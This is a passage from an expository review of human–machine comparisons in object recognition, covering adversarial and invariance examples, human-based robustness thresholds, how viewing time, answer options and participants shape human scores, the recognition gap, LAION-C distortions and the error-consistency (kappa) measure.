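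Building a distance measure that solves this problem is as hard as solving recognition itself. Tramèr and colleagues call a measure aligned with people if images with the same human label are always closer together than images with different labels. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new picture by finding the nearest labelled example, which would always have the right label. The uneven thresholds for Δv are a practical case of the same difficulty.

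### Networks that ignore real changes

Failing to react to a real change is the opposite of the usual adversarial failure. Tramèr and colleagues call an altered image *i′* an invariance adversarial example if

*f*(*i′*) = *f*(*i*), *h*(*i′*) ≠ *h*(*i*) and ‖*i′* − *i*‖ ≤ *ε*,

and people still see some definite category in it rather than nonsense. In one of their examples, a change to 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and networks that are too invariant still answer "3".

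Choosing *ε* carefully does not solve the problem. Let *ε*\* be the size of the smallest change that makes people label an image differently. Because norms do not match human perception, some changes larger than *ε*\* leave the human label the same. If an engineer sets *ε* below *ε*\*, the network may still misclassify images with these larger harmless changes. If the engineer raises *ε* to cover them, the network is also required to keep the same label after some changes that alter the human label.

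Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because in 2020 it was the only image collection on which networks could withstand large changes. A program altered 100 digits to resemble a different digit, changing each pixel by at most 40% of the brightness range. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on the same new digit. The program succeeded on 37% of its images and the researcher on 88%.

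They then tested a network by Zhang and colleagues that came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the standard test digits, no change within the 40% bound could make it give a label other than the original. On the program's 100 altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof was correct, but it often guaranteed a label that people no longer gave.

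The pattern held for other defences. When changing a limited number of pixels in a digit switched people's answer, an undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, while five defended networks agreed 27% to 58% of the time. Networks trained to withstand larger changes agreed with people less often.

These networks still score well on ordinary MNIST digits, perhaps because the digits are all centred and straightened. The test set may therefore contain no image halfway between a 3 and a 5 to expose the problem. Incidental features can also be reliable within MNIST. The number of bright pixels, for instance, predicts an 8 fairly well there, though presumably not in general. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on rotated and shifted digits, agreement with people improved, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

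A 40% bound on handwritten digits is much larger than the bounds researchers use for photographs, so these figures don't show that robust photograph classifiers have the same fault. Tramèr and colleagues argue that some may. They cite work by Tsipras and colleagues in which changes of about 13% of the brightness range (32/255) could blend one CIFAR-10 category into another, and note that some defences aimed for robustness to changes that large.

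### Do people really keep their answers?

Testing the premise on people requires a different definition of a mistake, because if a mistake is any answer that differs from the human one, no image can fool them. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) take the label that people give the unaltered image as the truth. They assume that the alteration is too small to change the correct label, then test whether people in a hurry get it wrong.

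Their 38 participants saw pictures for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a series of noise masks. In each session they chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The team had altered the pictures to mislead ten networks at once, after adding a blur that imitates the loss of sharpness away from the centre of gaze. In the main test, the changes went up to 32/255 of the brightness range, large enough to notice on a screen.

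Extra errors might only mean that the alteration made the picture harder to see. To control for this, the team also added the same pattern upside down, which kept its strength but meant it no longer lined up with the picture. In another condition, neither of the answers offered was correct and the changes were slightly larger, up to 40/255. For example, participants might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that had been altered so that networks classified it as a dog.

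Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate with the altered pictures than with clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than with the upside-down control. In all three groups, when neither answer was right, people were more likely than chance to choose the one the networks had been pushed towards. So the alterations carried some information about the target category that people could pick up at a glance.

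The effect is small, however. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which the altered images raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. Elsayed and colleagues report that, in 57% to 89% of cases, the same alterations misled two networks that the team had not used to make them. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the altered pictures and 8.9% with the control. They accept that part of the original effect may come from alterations that hide the details people need.

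They then removed the time limit and used smaller changes, between 2/255 and 16/255. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph and had to say, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants favoured the version that networks scored as more cat-like. The bias was 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two (95% confidence intervals), and it grew with *ε*.

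The participants were guessing which of two pictures of a truck was slightly more cat-like, not mistaking the truck for a cat. The experiments undermine the common belief that such changes mean nothing to people, but they don't refute the premise about labels, because a person can be slightly influenced by a change and still give the original label.

### Pictures with no human label

The premise does not cover images that show no object. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested people on these "rubbish images", which Buckner uses in his defence of neural networks. Participants saw 48 patterns and picked the label they thought the network had given each one. With two labels to choose from, they were right 74% of the time. With all 48 labels on the screen, 88% of participants agreed with the network at above-chance rates.

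*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed these data and found that the 88% figure is misleading. A participant who guessed would match the network on one image out of 48 on average, so anyone who matched it on two counted as agreeing at above-chance rates, as did half of those who matched it on one. By this standard, about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the network. On average, participants matched the network's label for about 10% of images, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 participants in the two versions of this experiment matched it on even half of the images.

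Agreement also depended on which wrong answers people were offered. Dujmović and colleagues showed people an image of a fluorescent orange curve, which a network had called a volcano, and offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, all of which can contain a glowing orange curve. With alternatives like these, agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. With random alternatives it was 49.8%. People seem to have ruled out labels by colour and shape, whereas the network was more than 99% confident in one label out of 1,000. Dujmović and colleagues also generated their own images resembling television static, and for these agreement was at chance.

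A standard of robustness based on keeping the right label doesn't cover patterns like these, so it must also require the machine to decline to answer when people recognise nothing.

Zhou and Firestone also tested altered handwritten digits, where the premise does apply. They asked participants how the network had classified each image, but did not let them choose the original digit. According to Dujmović and colleagues, participants picked the network's answer 16% of the time on average, compared with 11% by chance. We can learn little from this about whether the digits kept their human labels, because participants could not choose the original digit even if that was what they saw.

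### When the attack changes what people see

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the premise directly in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a network to withstand changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range (about 3%), a limit researchers commonly use for photographs. Under a standard set of attacks, the network correctly classified 73.7% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a record at the time. By the usual definition, it failed on the other 2,629.

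Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to classify these 2,629 attacked images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the whole test set, were invalid. Most of these no longer clearly showed anything. In the other 39%, which the team calls deceptive, most of the people confidently gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the picture now seemed to show a different animal or vehicle.

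On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly. If they had also correctly labelled every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%. This assumption is generous, since people make some mistakes on small, blurry pictures even without an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from many networks of different sizes, and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90% even with ever more and better training data. They conclude that perfect robustness on this test is impossible, because some of the attacked images no longer match their official labels.

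Removing the 727 invalid images raised the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%. The faulty premise therefore explains some of the network's apparent failures, but the network still scored 17 percentage points below the estimate for people.

The numbers are rough because all three raters belonged to the research team and saw the attacked version of each image before the clean one, which may have helped them with the clean ones. Their accuracy was much higher on the clean versions, so the attack caused most of their errors, though not all.

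The bound alone doesn't determine whether people will change their answers. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Gaziv and colleagues that an attack misleads people more easily if the attacked network had been trained to be robust. A likely explanation is that patterns that mean little to people can mislead an ordinary network but not a robust one, so an attack on a robust network has to change what the picture appears to show. The premise therefore becomes less reliable as networks improve. Under the same bound, a benchmark may score a weak network fairly but count many of a strong network's correct answers as errors.

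Bartoldson and colleagues therefore suggest having people check the attacked images and dropping the invalid ones from the test. This brings human judgement back into adversarial testing, much as Hu and colleagues used it for visible changes, but applies it to each image instead of as an average. The drawback is that people have to check new images for each new network or attack.

### What a human threshold leaves out

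If a robustness threshold is based on people's answers, any change they overlook counts as harmless. That is reasonable for frost or blur, which don't alter what is in the scene, but wrong when the overlooked change matters. Zhou and Firestone give the example of an attacker who alters a "Speed Limit 45" sign so that a car reads 75. Suppose instead that the authorities really had changed the limit to 75, and most people glancing at the sign still read 45. A machine that read 75 would be correct, but its answer would count as an error under the human threshold. A system that inspects welds should also react to a hairline crack, even if inspectors can't see it in the photograph.

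Eckstein and colleagues found in 2017 that people often miss giant targets in scenes, while deep networks do not. A designer who used people's answers to decide which size changes a machine may ignore would build this weakness into the requirement.

Machines can recognise some altered images that people can't. Veerabadran and colleagues note that networks trained on more data have overtaken people on some kinds of noise, and Li and colleagues later found the same for most of the distortions in LAION-C. Hu and colleagues present their rule as a minimum, so a machine can exceed it but gets no credit for doing so. If one network fails just beyond the human threshold and another keeps working in much thicker fog, both can meet the requirement equally well.

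An engineer can still measure that difference with artificial fog, because the correct label comes from the clear original. A photograph taken in real fog has no clear original, so once the fog is too thick for people to recognise the object, the engineer needs another source for the label, such as radar or a record of what was parked there.

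## Which people, shown what, and for how long

Hu and colleagues' thresholds come from people who saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and chose between two answers. With more time, the same people might have recognised cars in thicker fog. Every human score depends on experimental choices like these, and so does any comparison between that score and a machine's.

*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), from the University of Plymouth, shows how much the choices matter. The researchers used photographs from ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. CoCa, the best model they tested, learned from images paired with text. It chose from the same categories as people when they had to pick from a short list, and from ImageNet's 1,000 categories when people could type any name.

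| How people answered | Viewing time | Picture | People | CoCa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked from 10 categories | 50 ms | Whole scene | 86% | 92% |
| Picked from 10 categories | 200 ms | Whole scene | 92% | 92% |
| Picked from 9 categories | 50 ms | Whole scene | 86% | 92% |
| Typed any name | 50 ms | Whole scene | 71% | 70% |
| Typed any name | 50 ms | Cropped to the object | 83% | 75% |
| Typed any name | Unlimited | Whole scene | 94% | 70% |
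| Typed any name | Unlimited | Cropped to the object | 96% | 75% |

People scored between 71% and 96%. Depending on the row, CoCa beat them, matched them or fell more than 20 percentage points behind. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the three experiments had different participants and the ten-category test used its own photographs.

The choice of objects also affects how people compare with models. The researchers picked categories that networks found easy, moderate or hard, without considering how hard people found them. In the ten-category test, when people saw each image for 50 milliseconds, every model scored higher than they did on drills, plungers and safety pins. People scored higher than every model on plates and vases, and higher than all but CoCa on baskets. A test with more plates and fewer drills would have favoured people.

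### How long people look

A standard network performs the same calculation on every image, so it has no equivalent of a longer look. Researchers have to choose how long people see each image, and they usually show it briefly, with a mask to limit feedback in the brain. They disagree about how brief the viewing has to be. The Plymouth researchers assume that processing still runs mostly in one direction at 200 milliseconds. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, cite evidence that feedback within the visual system begins after about 80 milliseconds. If so, the usual 200 milliseconds gives people some help from feedback, which the networks lack.

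People can recognize ordinary objects after a brief look. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reports a test with viewing times from 25 to 2,000 milliseconds, in which people already did fairly well at 100 milliseconds. Response deadlines also affect accuracy. In *SATBench* (2022), participants had to respond at a timed beep, and the researchers warn that this makes accuracy look lower than in other studies.

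David Mayo, Jesse Cummings and colleagues measured how difficult an image is by its "minimum viewing time", which is how long people need to see it before they can identify the object. In their experiment, described in MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* (2023), people saw photographs from ImageNet and ObjectNet for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and chose from 50 categories. After more than 200,000 trials, the team found that both collections consisted mostly of images that people recognise quickly.

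This imbalance inflates machines' scores, because if 90% of a test set is easy, a model that fails on everything else can still score 90%. Larger models improved considerably on the easy images but less on the hard ones. Simon Kornblith of the AI company Anthropic, who did not take part in the work, said the best systems were still only a bit worse than people on images that people need time to recognise.

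Minimum viewing time does not measure the effort of finding an object in a cluttered scene, as the team acknowledges. *How hard can it be?* (2017) measures that effort by how long people took to decide whether a given kind of object was present in each of 11,540 photographs. A small bird in a tree may take a long time to find but very little time to recognise once found, so the two measures can rank the same photographs differently.

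Ollikka and colleagues tested people and networks on objects in unusual poses. The pictures showed 3D computer models of 51 kinds of object, upright and rotated, with no background. Half of the 24 participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. A flickering mask followed, and participants then chose between two names for the object. They later repeated the task without a time limit, and took about two seconds per picture on average.

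| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

On unusual poses, the five networks roughly matched people who saw each image for 40 milliseconds, but were more than 30 percentage points behind people who could look for as long as they liked. Gemini did about as well as people with unlimited time. Other multimodal models from 2024 varied widely. GPT-4o scored 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5%.

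Lifting the time limit changed more than viewing time. Participants had already seen the same pictures, and the two names were now on the screen from the start, so people could check the picture against each name. Extra time still clearly helps, because accuracy rose by almost 19 points between 40 and 150 milliseconds, a comparison these differences don't affect.

The choice of pictures could also have disadvantaged the networks. Ollikka and colleagues chose 45 of the 96 rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had got them wrong. But on the 51 that EfficientNet got right, the best of the five networks scored only 82%, while people with unlimited time were nearly perfect.

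Cutting people's viewing time lowered their scores to about the networks' level, but people and networks still tended to miss different pictures. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people got it right even when they saw it for only 40 milliseconds.

The right viewing time depends on the purpose of the comparison. A scientist modeling the first moments of vision should compare a network with people who get only a glimpse of the image. A hospital that wants a program to read X-rays should compare it with someone who can study the image for as long as the job allows.

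### Which answers people may give

People who saw whole scenes for 50 milliseconds scored 71% when they typed a name and 86% when they picked from nine categories. Both experiments drew on the same set of photographs. When people could type anything, they often called a helmet a ball, mug, bowl or plate. The nine categories didn't include "ball" or "bowl", which ruled out some of these mistakes.

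The wrong answers on the list also affect the results. Dujmović and colleagues found that people's agreement with a network on nonsense images nearly disappeared when the wrong labels were plausible. In the pose experiment, the wrong name was one that EfficientNet had rated highly for that picture. Similar networks would probably rate it highly too, whereas a person looking at a stretcher might never have thought of a matchstick.

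A test can also fail to detect something people perceive. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) shows this with sound. Earlier researchers had distorted voice commands so that a speech-recognition program still recognized them but people seemed to hear only noise. No listener could write the commands down, so the researchers concluded that 0% of people had understood them.

Lepori and Firestone made new clips by the same method and asked easier questions. In one experiment, participants heard each clip played forwards and backwards and said which version contained English. They were right 70.6% of the time, against 50% by chance. In another, the clip was a familiar phrase without its last word, such as "It is no use crying over spilled", and participants chose between two endings. They were right 67.6% of the time. They also chose between two answers to simple sums, and were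 right 64.6% of the time.

These scores show that people could make some sense of the distorted clips, though far less than they would of normal speech. The right test depends on the claim. Asking people to write down what they hear is a reasonable test of whether they can follow a command, but a forced choice is a better test of whether they hear any speech at all. Similarly, a person who can't name a blurred object may still be able to pick it from two options.

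### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies an older distinction from linguistics to such results. Competence is what a system knows, including the internal rules that explain its abilities, while performance is what it does when tested. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and a listener who gets lost in a very long sentence may only have run out of memory.

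Psychologists use the distinction to avoid underestimating infants and animals. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When researchers showed babies objects that seemed to float, they stared longer, as if surprised. Other differences remain even after researchers adjust the test. Chimpanzees can't speak, perhaps only because of the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

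Firestone recommends three ways of making a comparison between people and machines fair:

- Limit machines like humans. A network receives exact pixel values, while people view a screen through eyes that are sharp only near the centre of gaze. Some adversarial changes are too small to alter even one brightness step on an ordinary display, so they never reach a person's eyes. Elsayed and colleagues' simulated blur is one way to give a network an eye's limits.
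- Limit humans like machines. Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a network's own labels. Researchers can also shorten the viewing time, or ask people for several guesses when the machine gets several.
- Align the task to the species. Sometimes a fair test needs different materials for each participant. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give stickers to children and money to adults, because giving both the same reward would not test the same thing.

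These remedies are meant to test whether humans and machines process images alike, which Firestone explicitly separates from the question of how to build a good machine. Even for that purpose, it is hard to know when a researcher has made enough allowances. Firestone's example of a difference that remained after such allowances was that several networks could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. A larger standard network later learned to do so from 28,000 training images. As with Nim, a failure shows only that a particular system failed under the conditions tested.

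### The recognition gap

The third remedy overturned a well-known claim about human vision. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues repeatedly cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until most people could no longer identify the object. They found that recognition dropped suddenly. People might recognise an aeroplane from a patch that shows the cockpit and a wheel, but not from a slightly smaller one.

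The recognition gap measures this collapse as the share of people who recognise the smallest recognisable crop minus the share who recognise the next, unrecognisable one. If 90% recognise the first and 20% the second, the gap is 0.7. Ullman and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.71 for people, but the gap for machine vision programs on the same crops was only 0.14. They concluded that people use features and processes critical for recognition that the programs of the time lacked.

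The procedure favoured this result because the researchers searched for the exact point at which people fail, then tested the machines there. A program that needs to see more of the aeroplane may already have failed on larger crops. It might score 0.2 on the crop people recognise and 0.1 on the next, but that gap of 0.1 doesn't show whether its accuracy fell suddenly at some earlier point.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, searched for the point where the machine itself failed, using BagNet-33, a network that can handle images as small as 33 by 33 pixels. At each step, a program cropped the image or lowered its resolution by 20% and kept the version in which the network was most confident of the correct category. It stopped when every further version brought that confidence below 50%. On crops chosen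 this way, BagNet-33's average gap was 0.99 for Ullman and colleagues' photographs and was also large for a sample of ImageNet photographs.

| Who selected the crops | Who was tested | Recognition gap |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 0.71 |
| People | Machine vision programs | 0.14 |
| BagNet-33 | BagNet-33 | 0.99 |

The new result removes the evidence that only people show a sudden collapse in recognition. Funke and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Srivastava and colleagues, in which people had a small recognition gap on crops that a machine had selected. By Ullman and colleagues' reasoning, that small gap would mean people lack features critical for recognition, which is plainly false.

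The figure of 0.99 does not mean that recognition collapses more sharply in the machine than in people. The human figure compares the share of people who recognised each crop, and people differ from one another. The machine figure compares one network's confidence in the right category, which can drop from almost 1 to almost 0, as it did for a photograph of glasses (from 0.9999 to 0.0002). The machine's measure was stricter in one respect, since Funke and colleagues compared each smallest recognisable crop with the best recognised of the next crops, whereas Ullman and colleagues used the worst.

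The evidence is also narrow, since Funke and colleagues used only ten of the original photographs and one network, whose design restricts it to small patches. Their result refutes the claim that machines don't show a sudden collapse in recognition, but it doesn't show that all networks do. People and the network still differed in which parts of the picture they needed. Firestone considers this less important than a difference in the kind of process, but it matters for predicting which partly hidden objects a machine will miss.

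### Who takes part

Many studies test whoever is available. Ollikka and colleagues' participants were Finnish students, and the Plymouth researchers tested volunteers from their own psychology school. Students may be representative enough for a study of recognising mugs, but not for one of reading X-rays. MIT reports that Mayo's team wants medical systems compared against expert standards.

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, found that well-known comparisons often leave out how many people took part, how they were recruited or how much they differed. They also criticise the claim that He and colleagues' network surpassed human performance, because the claim was based on a single annotator. Bartoldson and colleagues used members of their own research team, which Cowley, Natter and colleagues advise against because team members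 may have fixed ideas about how to do the task.

Practice and prior experience can raise human scores. The more practised of the two ImageNet annotators made far fewer errors, although the two may also have differed in ability. When Cowley and colleagues tested learning from a single example, they tried to remove the advantage of prior experience by using invented, computer-generated objects named with letters. They also showed blurred reminders so that memory would not limit people's scores. On the easier images, people recognised a new category after one example 95.8% of the time, about as often as a category with five examples. The algorithm scored 92.7% on categories with five examples but 54.4% on the new one, which the researchers attribute to how it handled the unequal numbers of examples.

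Pay and attention matter especially online. Amazon Mechanical Turk pays by the task rather than by the hour, so a low rate gives people a reason to rush. Cowley and colleagues timed people in a pilot study and set the pay per task to work out to roughly $15 an hour. They also included easy questions to detect inattentive participants. Without such checks, researchers may mistake carelessness for a limit of human vision.

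Even careful participants differ in accuracy. The Plymouth researchers tested 398 people online, using images from nine categories shown for 50 milliseconds. Their average accuracy was 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points. CoCa scored 92%, which beat the average, but many individuals must have scored higher. "Better than humans" could therefore mean better than the average participant or better than the best one.

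An average can also hide how individuals behave. The researchers worked out which of the nine categories each person found easier or harder, and found 103 patterns. The most common pattern, shown by 65% of people, was to do about equally well on all nine. CoCa was the only model with this pattern.

Not all these differences reflect lasting variation in people's vision. When the same people repeated the test after a five-minute break, 40% showed a different pattern. They took the test on their own computers at home, so screens and distractions probably added to the spread. Still, the results make it hard to defend a single percentage as the human standard.

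Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 for *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2023), and even the four- to six-year-olds recognised distorted pictures better than networks trained on ImageNet alone. Children this young have seen far less than adults, so robustness does not seem to require an adult's experience. Brain-Score is a benchmark that ranks models by how closely their responses match those of human adults and other primates. Firestone points out that a small child, despite having a human brain, would almost certainly score poorly on it. So a low score on adult data doesn't by itself show that a system sees in a non-human way.

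Regulators sometimes have to choose one person as the standard. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane, uses a "competent and careful" human driver as the reference for which collisions a system should avoid. In its guidance, when another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. Real drivers are sometimes tired or looking at a phone, so a system that only matched the average driver could fall short of this standard. Measurements can inform these numbers, but requiring a careful driver instead of an average one is a judgement about acceptable risk.

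### What a study must report

Readers can use a human score only if they know how the researchers obtained it. A study should report:

- how many people took part, how the researchers recruited and paid them, and whether any belonged to the research team
- participants' age, relevant expertise and practice with the task
- how the researchers chose the images, and whether they used people's or a machine's failures to do so
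- the viewing time, any mask and any deadline for answering
- the exact question and the answers on offer, including how the researchers chose the wrong ones
- what the machine received instead, such as a different list of answers or extra training
- how the researchers checked attention, and whose data they excluded
- the spread of individual scores, and whether "human" means the average person, the best person or a majority vote

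## Scoring the comparison by accuracy and by shared errors

Researchers can compare people and a model on the same images by accuracy or by how often they make the same errors. Since 2018, models have caught up with people in accuracy, but they still share fewer errors with people than people share with each other.

### Accuracy from 2018 to 2021

In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, people outperformed GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 on nearly all of the twelve image distortions. These included random noise, lower contrast, rotation, and filters that remove either fine detail or coarse structure.

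Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). They kept the 16 categories and the 200-millisecond view but used 17 sets of distorted images. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025), four to six people typically judged each set, with 160 to 640 images at each distortion strength. In this retest, the networks with the most training data came close to human accuracy.

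An overall average from such data can mislead because the distortions vary so much in difficulty. Xu and colleagues reanalysed the human answers across 65 conditions, each a single distortion at a single strength. People did about as well in seven of them as on clean photographs, so those conditions show little about robustness. In another eleven, people did no better than guessing, so there was no human ability to match.

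### LAION-C and unfamiliar distortions

Models could also have caught up without becoming more robust, because their training images from the web included the noise and blur used in older tests such as ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues used a standard statistical measure of the distance between two sets of images to compare each test with LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own newer test, LAION-C.

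Li and colleagues applied each of LAION-C's six distortions at five strengths to 273 photographs in each of 16 categories, producing more than 130,000 distorted images. The 19 participants were students who worked in a darkened laboratory and could earn a small bonus for high accuracy. The table compares their accuracy, averaged over the five strengths, with that of the best of the 18 models with listed scores.

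| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a different picture of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short coloured strokes | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
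| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of grid cells in a checkerboard pattern | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Covers the image with small patches of other photographs | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best models clearly beat the best person on the last three distortions but only matched that person on the first three. At the strongest level of vertical lines, people still beat every model. The "best person" is the best of only about six, because each participant judged just two distortions, with 300 images of each. With 300 images, a score can easily be off by five percentage points by chance, which is more than the differences in the first three rows.

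The two multimodal models in the test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 54.1% and 50.2% over all six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person. But both did worse than the average person on mosaics and glitched images.

Li and colleagues think some models pick up cues from the visible background, which may partly explain why models did well on stickers and geometric shapes. Stickers cover about 66% of the object at the weakest setting and about 92% at the strongest. A model that infers a boat from a strip of water gives the right answer, but its score is poor evidence that it can recognise a mostly hidden boat.

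Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the earlier experiments, and had two more seconds to answer. They could look around the picture, so this was no longer a test of core object recognition. The extra time should have helped people, so it can't explain why the models beat them. But because the viewing times differ, the human scores from 2018 and 2025 can't be treated as a single series.

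A low score on LAION-C might only mean that the distortion has destroyed the content of the image. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large network, which means they trained it further, on about 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. At the strongest level of vertical lines it went from 19.4% to 90.0%. (The paper gives inconsistent figures for geometric shapes and stickers, but accuracy rose in all of them.)

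So most of the images contain enough information for some system to classify them. The strongest mosaics may be an exception, since accuracy on them reached only 47.7%. The fine-tuned network's scores are not a target for ordinary models, because it was trained on the exact distortions and probably learned to use features that people don't. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C because that would make its distortions familiar too.

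### How error consistency works

Error consistency, a measure of shared errors that Geirhos and colleagues adapted from the social sciences in 2020, uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ). Researchers first mark every answer right or wrong. Two observers count as agreeing on an image if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

Suppose the observers have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are independent. The chance that both are right is then *p*₁*p*₂, and the chance that both are wrong is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Together these give the agreement to expect by luck:

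expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, if a person gets 90 of 100 images right and a model gets 80 right, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If both are wrong on the same seven images, the person alone misses three and the model alone misses thirteen, which leaves 77 that both get right. They therefore agree on 84 of the 100 images, and κ is (0.84 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.38.

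With the same two accuracies, κ changes as follows when the errors overlap more or less.

| Images both get wrong | Images both get right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| 2 (as expected if errors are independent) | 72 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 7 | 77 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 10 (all of the person's errors) | 80 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

A κ of 1 means that two observers miss exactly the same images. This person and model can't reach it, because the model makes ten more errors than the person.

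In the 2020 study, ten people and 16 standard networks classified silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People agreed with one another well beyond chance about which pictures were hard, and the networks agreed with one another even more in all three experiments. But κ between people and networks was close to zero for the line drawings and the combined pictures. Networks that scored higher on ImageNet did not agree with people any more than the others did.

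Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections. Other researchers had described it as the best current model of the brain's object-recognition pathway. Its errors were much like those of ResNet-50, which has no feedback. This kind of feedback was therefore not enough to produce human-like errors.

### What lowers kappa besides a different strategy

Kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement that two accurate observers reach by chance, but accuracy still affects it, as Klein and colleagues explain in a 2025 paper. If two observers are equally accurate, κ can be interpreted as the share of images on which one copies the other's result, right or wrong, while answering independently on the rest.

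If the model and the person differ in accuracy, κ is the share of images on which one copied the other, multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch. In the worked example, a κ of 0.38 could come from a model that copied the person on 56% of images or from a person who copied the model on 31%, so κ alone isn't enough to tell how much the two have in common.

A large difference in accuracy also limits how high κ can go. On LAION-C's luminance checkerboard, the average person scored 53.1% and one of the strongest models, EVA-G, scored 97.2%. Even if that person had also missed every image the model missed, κ would be only about 0.06. Li and colleagues report values from about 0 to 0.4 across all their models, and conclude that the best ones use different strategies from people. That may be right, but on a distortion like this one, κ would be low for any model so much more accurate than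 people.

Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right half the time. κ then equals the share of answers the model would have copied from people, whatever the model's accuracy. This makes κ easier to interpret, but the model's accuracy still limits how high κ can be, because a model that is nearly always right can't have copied many answers from someone who is wrong half the time.

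Kappa is also unstable when observers make very few errors. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) gives an example with about 100 images. If two observers are both right on 49 images, both wrong on 49, and differ on two, adding one more image that both get wrong leaves κ at 0.96. But if they are both right on 96 images, both wrong on one, and differ on two, the same addition raises κ from 0.49 to 0.66.

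The problem is similar when observers are close to guessing. With 16 categories, a guesser is wrong about 94% of the time, so two guessers agree on most images because both are wrong. κ then depends on the few images they guess correctly. If one observer gets every image right, or every image wrong, κ is zero unless the other does the same, in which case the formula divides by zero.

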